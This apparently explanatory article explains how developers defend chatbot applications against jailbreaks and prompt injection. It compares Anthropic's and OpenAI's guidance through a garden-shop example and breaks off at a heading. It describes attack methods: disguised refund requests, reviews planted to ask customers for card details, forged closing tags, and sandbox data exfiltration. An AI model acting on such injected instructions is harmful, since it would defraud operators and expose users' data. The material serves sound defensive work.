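# Defending applications against jailbreaks: what developer documentation recommends, how it is tested and where it fails

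## What jailbreaks are and which defences a developer controls

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a language model to produce something forbidden by the model's maker or by the developer of an application built on it. Makers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse certain requests. They also sell access to the models, and a bank or shop that wants a chatbot usually rents one and adds its own rules. People have shared ways around the makers' rules on social media since ChatGPT came out, and companies that sell access now publish guides for developers on defending applications.

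The guides recommend guardrails, a loose word for any measure around or inside a model that keeps its inputs, outputs or actions within set rules. Some come with the model, and the developer cannot change them. Others exist only if the developer builds them, and a developer can easily assume that someone else already has.

### Who the attacker is

An online shop that sells garden machinery might run a customer-service chatbot on a rented model. The chatbot answers questions about products, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to £50. Its developer uses a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's messages, to tell the model to discuss only the shop's products and refund only returned orders.

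A customer can jailbreak the shop's chatbot by getting it to explain how to build a weapon, which breaks one of the model maker's rules, or to write a rude poem about a competitor, which perhaps only the shop would object to. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes both as "direct prompting attacks", its term for any attack in which the attacker is the main user of the system. The category also includes direct prompt injection, in which the user supplies instructions that compete with more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. For example, a customer might get a refund by disguising a message as a policy change from head office.

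Usage of the term "jailbreaking" varies. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the list of risks published by the software-security non-profit OWASP, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It counts a user's prompt as direct injection even if the user triggers the model's misbehaviour by accident. The label makes little difference to the shop, since the troublesome text comes from the customer either way.

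In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who puts instructions in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads for the user. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot whether a hedge trimmer is quiet, and the chatbot might look through the product reviews to find out. An attacker could have planted a review containing instructions for the model to ask for card details. Both Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* and Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields, a filter it offers with its cloud models, distinguish attacks by a hostile user from attacks by a hostile third party.

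The planted review can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the review as one run of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older database flaw that let attackers slip a command into a field meant for data. Programmers fixed that flaw by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, without separating instructions from data, so he thinks a comparable fix may never arrive.

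### Why trained refusals fail

The model maker's training is the first defence against a hostile user seeking a forbidden answer. The usual explanation for its weakness comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes.

They called the first "competing objectives". Model makers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker looks for wording that sets them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless in itself. Sometimes the model then obeys instead of refusing.

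Their second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a very wide range of text, including rare languages, codes and odd formats, but the examples that teach it to refuse cover a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. They used 32 harmful requests from the makers' own red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) and 317 others. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on all 32 red-teaming requests and on more than 96% of the requests overall. Those models and percentages are long out of date, but *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) still relies on the explanation. It adds a finding by Zhao and colleagues that open-weight models encode the harmfulness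 of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can encode a request as harmful and still answer it.

Model makers can train a model to refuse harmful requests that have been disguised. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a method that pairs 100 plainly harmful requests with disguised versions and trains the model to give both the same refusal. The test set contained new requests in the same format, so it could not measure how well the training works against other kinds of disguise.

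### One request from account to log

Suppose the hostile customer now sends the shop's chatbot a message. It passes several points at which somebody could stop it.

The developer controls user accounts. The shop decides whether customers must log in, how many messages they may send in an hour and whom to ban. NIST lists identity checks, query limits and bans among the measures against direct attacks, and Anthropic advises developers to slow down or ban users who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks.

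**An input screen** checks the message, often with a small model, before the main model sees it. A model trained or instructed to judge whether a message or answer breaks a policy is called a guard model. The developer decides whether to have a screen and what it should look for, but control is often shared. Microsoft runs Prompt Shields and lets the developer choose whether a detection blocks the message or only labels it. The small model that Anthropic suggests for screening has its maker's own safety classifiers, which may prevent it from processing the message.

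Wei and colleagues argued that a safeguard needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because an attacker can otherwise phrase a request so that the main model understands it but a smaller screening model does not. NIST adds that a screen may fail on the same inputs as the main model. If two checks each catch 90% of attacks but miss the same ones, they still catch only 90% together.

The developer writes the system prompt, and the model's maker trains the model. A shop, for example, can tell the model to refuse requests for discounts, but how reliably the model follows that instruction when users try to get around it depends on training that the shop had no part in. OWASP similarly says that developers can build safeguards into system prompts and input handling, but that effective prevention of jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training.

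Developers have more control over the tools than over any other part of the path. In the refund example, the shop's software pays the refund and the model can only request it. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and to set limits in ordinary code. The refund tool should itself check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the goods have been returned and that the sum is under £50. Those checks hold even when the jailbreak succeeds, but they don't prevent harm from the text itself, such as the rude poem or weapon instructions.

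Tools also let in indirect injections, because the planted review reaches the model as a tool result. In many of its own products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect such results before the model acts on them. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in July 2026, describes a test with and without these probes. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 scenarios without the probes and in 4 with them. Developers who rent the model for a shop should not assume they have those probes. In its guide, Anthropic tells developers to set up their own screen for tool results.

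An **output filter** checks the model's answer before the customer sees it. Either the developer or the model's maker may run one. The developer's filter can look for things the maker couldn't know about, such as a discount the shop never offered. An output filter can also catch disguised requests that an input screen misses, because the answer is often in plain language, though an attacker can ask for the answer to be disguised too.

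The developer controls what the application logs. David C suggests keeping enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs and every tool call. Attackers rarely succeed on the first try, so repeated failed calls to a refund tool from one account may be the first sign that someone is practising an attack.

### Attack success rates and repeated tries

Attack success rate is the share of forbidden goals that an attacker achieves. If a tester lists 50 things the shop's chatbot must never do and gets it to do 10 of them, the rate is 20%. The rate means little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker was tested. A fixed test uses attacks collected beforehand and does not adapt them to the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence's responses and changes method until an attack works, which is closer to what a determined customer would do. The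 worst result for a defender is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many or all forbidden requests without being redesigned for each.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When another model graded the answers on how specific and convincing they were, the same attack scored 2.7%. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

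Then there is the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons of success rates to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another. The arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

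1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and about 95% after 300. A customer with a simple script could send 300 messages in an afternoon, so a chatbot that resists 99% of attempts may still be unsafe.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect without a jailbreak when they sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. The grading model found no successes when it checked one answer per request. With 100 answers per request, it found successes for half of the requests, although some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic.

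Real attempts are not independent. When some requests are harder than others, putting the average success rate into the formula overstates how many will eventually succeed, sometimes badly. Suppose that half of all forbidden requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that 95% of requests will succeed within 300 attempts. The true figure is just under 50%, because half of the requests never succeed.

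*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a forecasting method. It assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded after N tries then shrinks roughly as C/Nᵅ, where C and α depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests. This is much slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula. With α at 0.5, halving this share takes four times as many attempts. It also means that an attack's success rate on the first attempt is a poor guide to its success rate over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

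Measured success rates are lower than the formula predicts. In an indirect injection test that Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 15 attempts would be about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The coding test shows the same pattern. Without probes, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would break about 67% of the scenarios, but the attacker broke 13 of 40, about a third.

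This is not very reassuring, since 20% is still more than six times 3.1%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may also do better on the hundredth try than on the first. The developer's best defence is probably to detect the attacker and ban the account before many more attempts can be made, since repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

### False alarms

A filter that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate has to be reported with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks.

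Even a low false positive rate can mean many mistakes when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop's chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are hostile, and its input screen catches 95% of the hostile requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
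| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 flag real attacks, or about 9%. That share would still be about 9% if the screen caught all 1,000 attacks, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half. Developers should also be wary of accuracy figures from test sets with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, because on such a set 99% of this same screen's alarms would be correct.

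How the shop handles flagged messages therefore matters about as much as the screen itself. Blocking all of them would turn away ten honest requests for each attack it stopped. Microsoft suggests that developers who have trouble with false positives switch from blocking messages to labelling them, which lets the developer send flagged messages to a slower and better check.

A developer can also count flags per customer. If the errors were independent, an honest customer who sent 20 messages would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more, so three flags would be decent evidence of bad intent. But false alarms cluster, as successful attacks do. An honest customer who asks which poison will kill a tree stump may trigger a crude screen with every follow-up question, and a shop that bans customers after three flags would ban them.

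## Anthropic's guide: screening, system prompts and untrusted content

Anthropic's advice to developers is on one web page, which lists measures against hostile users and a longer set against indirect prompt injection. The page includes no figures for how much any of them helps. Anthropic publishes tests of its models elsewhere, and these are relevant to a few of the measures. For the rest, developers can only reason about how the measures work and where they would fail.

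### A small model reads the message first

The first measure, which Anthropic calls a harmlessness screen, uses a small, cheap model to check input. Anthropic currently suggests Claude Haiku 5.5, which it released in October 2026. The application puts the customer's message in a short prompt and asks the model whether the content refers to harmful, illegal or explicit activities. The developer restricts the reply to one field, `is_harmful`, which must be true or false.

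The 2024 edition of the guide, Anthropic's *Mitigating jailbreaks & prompt injections*, used a cruder method, in which the developer began the model's answer with an opening bracket and the model completed it with Y or N. Software can read the newer format more reliably because the model can't return free text where the program expects a verdict, but the format doesn't make the verdict more likely to be correct.

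When Haiku 5.5's own safety classifiers block the screening question, the reply has a "refusal" code and no verdict. Anthropic tells developers to treat the message as harmful in that case.

Suppose the garden shop's developer writes code that blocks a message only when `is_harmful` is true. If a message sets off the classifiers, the screen's response lacks that field, so the code sends the message on to the main model. The screen then fails on the kind of message it was meant to stop, and an attacker who noticed could provoke refusals on purpose to get past it. A safer rule is to pass a message only when the screen returns an explicit "false", which also blocks messages when the screen times out or returns a garbled reply.

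The advice on refusals is recent. In August 2026 Anthropic still recommended the older Haiku 4.5 for screening and did not mention refusals. According to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*, Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards for a narrow set of high-risk cybersecurity requests, which is probably why Anthropic added the advice. A developer who copied the August example and later changed only the model's name could have introduced this gap without noticing.

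The screening question needs rewriting for most applications. Applied literally, Anthropic's example question would flag a customer who reports a stolen parcel, because she is referring to an illegal activity. It would pass a customer who falsely claims to have returned a lawnmower if the message mentioned nothing harmful. The shop would do better to ask whether the customer is seeking dangerous instructions or trying to get around the refund rules.

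The screen in Anthropic's example also checks only the user's latest message. If an attacker spreads a request over ten messages, each may look harmless on its own. The developer can include the recent conversation in each check, but this costs more and gives the small model more text to misinterpret.

Anthropic publishes no accuracy figures for Haiku 5.5 as a screen. The closest evidence comes from tests of its own answers to users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, against 3.05% for Haiku 4.5, and responded safely to 99.71% of harmful ones. Those tests used a near-final version of the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site. Screening messages for another model is a different task, and few of the shop's customers raise sensitive topics,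 so the shop's false positive rate could be well below 0.82%, or well above it if the screening question is badly worded.

### What a million checks cost

Suppose each check uses 250 input tokens, 100 for the customer's message and 150 for instructions, and 10 output tokens. CNA says Haiku 5.5 costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for prompts shorter than 100,000 tokens. The prices of the two earlier screening models come from the programmer Simon Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*.

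| Screening model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of a million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 | $1.25 | $75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $300 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $30 |

The true figure for Haiku 5.5 is a little higher because the model splits text into slightly more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* notes.

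Answering the messages costs far more than screening them. Suppose the main model reads 2,000 tokens for each reply, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and writes 300. With Claude Fable 5.2, which Willison (2026) lists at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a million replies would cost $28,000, and screening would add about 0.1%. If the shop used Haiku 5.5 for the replies too, the replies would cost $350, and screening would add about 9%.

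So money is hardly a reason to leave out the screen. Delay and false alarms are bigger drawbacks, since a single lost lawnmower sale could outweigh the $30. The developer can avoid most of the delay by starting both models at once and withholding the answer until the screening result arrives, provided the main model cannot use its tools before then.

### Known patterns and written values

Anthropic next advises developers to filter messages for known injection patterns. This adds a check for signs of manipulation to the harmlessness screen's check of a message's subject, so the filter might catch a customer who disguises a refund request as a policy change from head office.

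The simplest filter checks messages against a list of phrases. It takes very little compute and stops attacks copied unchanged from the internet, but a small rewording defeats it. An innocent customer who writes "please ignore my last message, I've found the order number" might well trigger it too.

In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that keyword filters can be "hard to implement at scale", because attackers keep changing their language. Anthropic left this warning out of a later, shorter edition, and the current page doesn't include it either. Keyword filters haven't improved since then, so a developer who reads only the current page may expect too much of them.

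All the editions suggest instead giving a language model examples of known jailbreaking language and having it check whether a new message resembles them. This should catch many rewordings. But the examples only cover past attacks, so the developer has to keep adding new ones, and the small model still has to detect attacks whose disguise may have been designed for a larger model.

The next measure is the wording of the system prompt. Anthropic's example, for an invented company, lists values such as honesty, compliance with the law and company policy, and protection of personal data. It also gives the exact sentence the model should use to refuse. Because the wording is fixed, the shop's software can count refusals in the logs and see which customers keep receiving them.

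The 2024 example was vaguer and consisted mainly of instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. Even with the current one, the shop would need to add its own policy to the prompt. A general promise to follow company policy has little effect without the policy itself, because the prompt is the model's only source for the rule that the shop refunds only returned orders.

A system prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5.5 on political questions with and without the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site. A few lines of that prompt direct the model to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. The model acknowledged other points of view in 60.2% of cases with the prompt and 41.4% without it. Even with the prompt, it failed to do so about 40% of the time, although nobody was trying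 to make it ignore the instruction.

Results against hostile users are mixed. In its system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, two of its larger models, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations. But Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 did worse with the claude.ai prompt in election tests, where a simulated user tried over several messages to get the model to break the election rules, for instance by helping to mislead voters. Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of these conversations without a system prompt and 87% with the claude.ai prompt. For Haiku 5.5 the figures were 99% and 98%.

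The claude.ai prompt covers many subjects, so the election result is weak evidence about a single-purpose prompt. It does suggest that a longer prompt is not necessarily safer. A developer who adds rules should rerun old tests to see whether the new text has weakened anything.

Anthropic recommends slowing down or banning repeat offenders, regularly checking the model's outputs for signs of a successful attack, and revising the prompts and filters in response. Monitoring cannot stop the first successful attack, but it can reveal one that every other measure missed. The shop may find the clearest signs outside the chat logs, in refunds for goods that were never returned.

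### A chatbot that decides whether to run its own check

The guide ends with an example of layered safeguards, a financial adviser chatbot called AcmeFinBot. Its system prompt sets out general directives, such as obeying US securities rules, followed by three steps. The chatbot must check the user's query with a tool named `harmlessness_screen`, answer the query if it complies, and otherwise give a set refusal. The tool passes the query to a model that returns true or false.

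This arrangement makes the check depend on the model under attack, which has to call the tool, send it the right text and act on the result. A jailbreak that makes the model ignore its system prompt can also make it ignore the screening step, since that step is just an instruction in the same prompt.

The developer can avoid the problem by running the screen in ordinary code:

```
verdict = screen(message)
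if verdict is not an explicit "false":
    send the set refusal and stop
answer = main_model(system_prompt, conversation, message)
```

Here the main model never receives a message the screen has flagged, and nothing the customer writes can make the program skip its first line. A customer can still fool the screen, but has to do so separately from fooling the main model.

Suppose the main model resists 95% of attacks and the screen would catch 80%. If the program runs the screen first and the two fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If the main model runs the screen, and the attacks that beat the model also make it skip the screen, 5% get through and the screen adds nothing. When the program runs the screen, the real figure would probably lie between 1% and 5%, because two models from the same company are likely to miss some of the same attacks.

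The first measure in Anthropic's guide is to screen messages before they reach the main conversation, so the AcmeFinBot example further down contradicts the guide's own advice. The example has changed little since the edition that recommended Claude 3 Haiku, apart from the format of the verdict. The contradiction is unfortunate because developers often copy examples more faithfully than they follow the surrounding text.

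### What the 2024 edition left out

In its 2024 guide, Anthropic described both jailbreaks and prompt injections as prompts that users craft. A shop that followed the guide closely would have screened every customer's message but passed product reviews to the model unchecked. By August 2026, Anthropic had separated the two threats and added eight measures for untrusted content.

| | 2024 | August 2026 | Current |
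|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested screening model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Form of the verdict | Y or N | True or false | True or false |
| Rule for a refusal by the screen | None | None | Counts as harmful |
| Warning about keyword filters | Yes | No | No |
| Measures for untrusted content | None | Eight | Eight |

The split matters partly because developers now build applications that read text from many more sources. An assistant that opens emails and web pages can receive hostile text from any sender or site, whereas a chatbot that only talks to customers can receive it only from them.

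The two threats also call for different responses. The shop can refuse a hostile customer or close the account. A customer whose question happened to retrieve a planted review has done nothing wrong, so the application has to deal with the review and still answer her.

### Keeping content apart from instructions

Anthropic's developer interface divides a conversation into labelled parts, including the system prompt, the user's text and tool results. Anthropic tells developers to put third-party content only in tool results, because it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there. If a developer pasted a review into the system prompt, any instructions in it would carry the shop's authority, and in the user's text they could pass for the customer's request.

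The label works only through that training. The interface does not block Claude from obeying a tool result the way an operating system blocks a program from opening a locked file.

For the same reason, developers should keep their own instructions out of tool results. If each result from the shop's search tool ended with a request to mention the spring sale, Claude might ignore the request or report it as a suspected injection. Anthropic says to send these instructions in a user turn after the result or, on models that support it, in a system message partway through the conversation.

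The guide also recommends telling the model what any untrusted content is and where it came from, for example "customer review, author not verified". The system prompt should also state that nothing returned by a tool can override the developer's instructions or the user's original request. In Anthropic's version of this policy, the model treats any instructions in such content as information to report to the user.

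The policy causes problems when the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document. If a user asks an assistant to do the tasks listed in an email, an assistant that applies the policy strictly would only describe them. The developer then has to decide which documents the model may take instructions from, or have the user confirm each action.

### What JSON encoding guarantees

Anthropic also recommends JSON-encoding third-party text. JSON is a common format for passing data between programs. Each piece of text goes between quotation marks under a name, and where the text contains a quotation mark of its own, the encoder puts a backslash in front of it. A review might look like this:

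```
{"source": "customer review", "verified": false,
 "body": "The \"quiet\" setting is still loud."}
```

A parser, the software that reads the format, treats a quotation mark preceded by a backslash as part of the review and one without a backslash as the end of it. Decoding therefore returns whatever the reviewer typed, unchanged and in the same field, and the other fields keep the values the shop gave them.

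Plain tags don't guarantee that a reviewer's text stays inside the review. If the shop marked the start and end of each review with tags, a reviewer could type the closing tag and then add text that appears to be outside the review, such as a forged note that shop staff had checked what follows. In properly encoded JSON, the forged note stays inside the `body` field.

The guarantee holds for parsers, not language models. A model receives the backslashes and field names as tokens like any others, and has only learned from examples how people normally use them. It will usually recognise where the review ends, but it can still read the text inside, so a planted instruction to ask for card details can work without breaking out of its field. The model may follow the instruction even when it recognises that it came from the review.

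Anthropic overstates its case when it says the encoding makes it "unambiguous that this is data, not a directive". That is true for the shop's software, but not for the model. Encoding removes one way of forging authority, but the text is just as persuasive to the model as before.

Developers can also lose the guarantee by encoding the content incorrectly. They need a proper JSON library, because code that only puts quotation marks around a review doesn't add backslashes before the quotation marks inside it. They also need to encode the content separately from the request. Requests to Anthropic are in JSON, but decoding the request removes that layer of encoding. In Anthropic's example, the developer encodes the email first as data and then again as part of the request, so one layer remains when the model reads it.

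Anthropic's own screening examples leave out this protection and put the customer's message or the tool's output between plain tags. The screening model can misread a forged closing tag as easily as the main model can, so developers should probably encode the text there too.

### Limiting what a successful injection can do

These ways of presenting content are all meant to make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction. Anthropic also advises developers to apply least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the access its job requires, which reduces the damage when the model does obey.

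A shop's chatbot does not need to issue refunds while it is reading reviews to find out whether a hedge trimmer is quiet, so the shop's software can withhold the refund tool until the customer asks about an order. The order-lookup tool can return a delivery date without an address or payment details, because no prompt can make the model leak data it never received.

Anthropic also recommends running tools in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and networks. Data can still leak through the connections a sandbox allows. VentureBeat describes a test by the security firm PromptArmor on Cowork, an Anthropic product that can work with files on a user's computer. The testers put a file containing hidden instructions in a folder of confidential data. Claude then sent private data out of the sandbox through Anthropic's own internet address, which the sandbox had to allow. The attack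 worked with a Haiku model and with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

Least privilege gives less protection against harm done through conversation. If a planted review gets the chatbot to ask for card details, the customer may type them in without the chatbot using any tool. The shop needs an output filter to catch such requests, and a simple one would be enough because its chatbot never has a good reason to ask for a card number.

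### Screening what tools return

Anthropic recommends a second screen for tool results. The application runs the tool and sends the raw output to Haiku 5.5 to check for instructions meant to redirect the assistant. If Haiku detects any, the application gives the main model an error or a stripped summary instead of the output. Here too, a refusal by the screening model counts as a positive result.

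This question is worded more carefully than the harmlessness screen. Anthropic tells the screening model to judge only whether such instructions are present, not whether they would succeed. Otherwise a small model would have to predict how a larger one would react, and it might dismiss a clumsy instruction that the larger model would follow.

The screening model also reads the attacker's text, so a planted instruction can target it. This was a serious weakness in August, when the guide recommended Haiku 4.5 and developers who followed it were using a weak model to protect stronger ones. On an injection benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan with British and American government institutes, an attacker succeeded against Haiku 4.5 within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time. Anthropic reports rates of 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for the larger Opus 5.5.

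That was more reasonable than it sounds, because the benchmark tests models that can take actions, while a screening model has no tools and can only reply true or false. An attacker who takes control of the screening model can get one input past it, but still has to get the same text past the main model.

These checks cost more than checks on customers' messages because web pages and documents are longer. At 5,000 tokens per result, a million checks with Haiku 5.5 would cost about $500. Above 100,000 tokens, the price per token is five times as high, so splitting very long documents may save money, though it risks cutting an instruction in half.

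Finally, Anthropic tells developers to attack their own applications before release with documents, emails and tool results that contain injections. It does not say how many tests are enough. If a developer runs 50 independent tests and none succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tests without a success. These results cover only the kinds of attack that the developer thought to test.

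### Results with and without Anthropic's added safeguards

Anthropic has measured the effect of some safeguards, but only those it runs in its own products. In May 2026 it tested Opus 4.8 in a coding environment against an automated attacker from Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without the safeguards and 2.09% with them, a fall of about 70%. In the Opus 5 coding test two months later, the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts fell from 13 to 4, almost the same proportional drop.

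In web browsers the change from one model to the next was larger. VentureBeat's headline figure for Opus 4.8 was a 31% attack success rate before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios against Opus 5 with the safeguards in Anthropic's own software. By the same arithmetic as for the developer's 50 tests, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, which would be high for an assistant that reads thousands of pages a day.

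Attack success against Haiku 5.5 varied widely with the task and the attacker. Without added safeguards, attackers on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 0.2% of the time in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. Separately, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios, and fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded. The same attacker had succeeded against Haiku 4.5 on 58% of attempts in coding and 19% in computer use.

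The near-zero result is less impressive than it looks, because Gray Swan had trained that attacker against earlier Claude models. The attacker may have learned weaknesses that Anthropic has since removed, and one trained against Haiku 5.5 itself might find others. The 24.4% result on screen use is a better guide for a cautious developer.

Developers who rent a model should plan around the figures measured without safeguards, except perhaps for computer use. Anthropic said in the August edition of the guide that it runs additional classifiers on screenshots for developers using its computer-use tool. When these classifiers detect a possible injection, they steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation.

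None of this measures how much JSON encoding, a written policy or a Haiku screen helps a developer. The shop could find out by running the same attacks with a defense switched on and then off, as Anthropic did with its own safeguards. It should also send a few thousand ordinary customer messages through both versions to count the false alarms.

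## OpenAI's guide: narrow inputs, moderation and user identifiers

Most of Anthropic's measures inspect or label text that other people have written freely. The most distinctive advice in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* is to accept less free text. OpenAI suggests limiting how much users can type and how long the model's answers can be. It also prefers drop-down menus to text boxes, and answers taken from checked material to ones the model composes.

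### A support bot with less room

The length limits are easy to add, but they are the weakest part of the advice. Some jailbreaks depend on elaborate set-ups that would not fit in a 300-character input box, and an answer capped at 150 tokens, or about 110 words, leaves little room for weapon instructions. But a user can falsely claim to have returned a lawnmower in one sentence, and the chatbot can agree to a refund just as briefly.

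Menus give much more protection. The garden shop could replace its chat box with two menus, one listing 200 products and the other 15 common questions. That allows 3,000 combinations, few enough for staff to check an answer to each before release. The shop could then store the answers and serve them without calling the model. Its server would still have to reject any value that isn't on the menus, because a customer with a little technical knowledge can bypass the web page and send the server any text.

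A milder redesign lets customers type freely but limits the answers to prewritten text. OpenAI's example is a support bot that sends each customer the best-matching help article. The model returns only an article number, and the shop's software checks that the article exists and displays it. A jailbreak can then get the customer the wrong article, but it can't make the bot display text the model wrote.

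The shop loses the flexibility it wanted from a chatbot. A customer whose mower stalls only on wet grass, and only since she changed the blade, gets the general article on stalling. She can't ask a follow-up question that combines two articles, and if she writes in Polish she gets an answer in English. Some customers will phone instead, which costs the shop more than the chatbot did.

Narrowing the input is less of a problem for refunds. A form can list the customer's own orders and offer a menu of reasons, and ordinary code can decide the rest. The shop should probably move refunds to a form and keep free text for product advice, where a wrong answer does less harm.

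Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* similarly advises developers to restrict users to a limited set of prompts, or to restrict Claude to material the developer already has. The second option is weaker than OpenAI's help-article design if Claude still writes the answers in its own words.

### What the Moderation API scores

Where users can still enter free text, OpenAI recommends its Moderation API, which checks text and images for harmful content at no charge. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, its model scores each input in 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, advice on illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each score, from 0 to 1, is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Only six categories work on images.

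None of the 13 categories covers jailbreak attempts. A request for weapon instructions should trigger the category for violent illicit acts, however politely the customer words it. But a message disguised as a policy change from head office contains nothing harmful, so it would probably score close to zero in every category. The service also doesn't check text against the shop's own rules, so a discount that the shop never offered will pass.

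The developer can send the customer's message to the service before the main model sees it, and the model's answer before the customer sees it. Alternatively, the developer can ask for moderation scores in the same request that generates the answer. This saves work but can't screen inputs, because the scores arrive after the main model has read the message and answered it. If the shop streams answers word by word, the scores arrive only after the last word, when the customer has already read the whole answer.

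OpenAI describes the scores as signals for the developer's own policy and warns against using them to block content automatically. A refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. A reply that gives a suicidal customer a helpline number presumably can too, and blocking that reply would be worse than letting it through. A moderation step can also fail and return an error instead of scores. OpenAI's sample code stops when this happens, and a developer who leaves out that check has the same gap as one who ignores refusals from Anthropic's screening model.

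OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the moderation model. After an upgrade, an application that blocks everything scoring above 0.4 may block more content than it used to, or less.

### When the answer is easier to catch than the question

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured how much it helps to check a model's answers when the questions are disguised. They applied several kinds of attack to 417 harmful requests and ran both the messages and the answers through OpenAI's moderation model.

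When they encoded the requests and sent them to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the filter flagged 10% of the messages and 59% of the answers. Neither check flagged anything in 41% of cases, so checking the messages added almost nothing to checking the answers. A grading model judged that 71% of the requests had received a harmful answer, so between 12% and 41% of all requests produced a harmful answer that neither check flagged.

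Attacks that build up over a conversation gave the opposite result. The filter flagged 76% of inputs but only 10% of outputs, although the grader counted 43% of the attempts as successful. Unless the grader was wrong about many of them, the output check missed most of the harmful answers. Developers who can't predict which kind of attack they will face need both checks.

Even when the requests were undisguised, the moderation model caught only 77% of them, while the open-weight guard model Llama Guard caught 96%. It also flagged 5% of harmless requests on matching topics, such as the history of bomb technology. It should wrongly flag customers' questions about hedge trimmers far less often. The attack results may overstate how well the filter works, because Xin and colleagues mostly used attacks that were not designed to get past filters.

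### From login to loss of access

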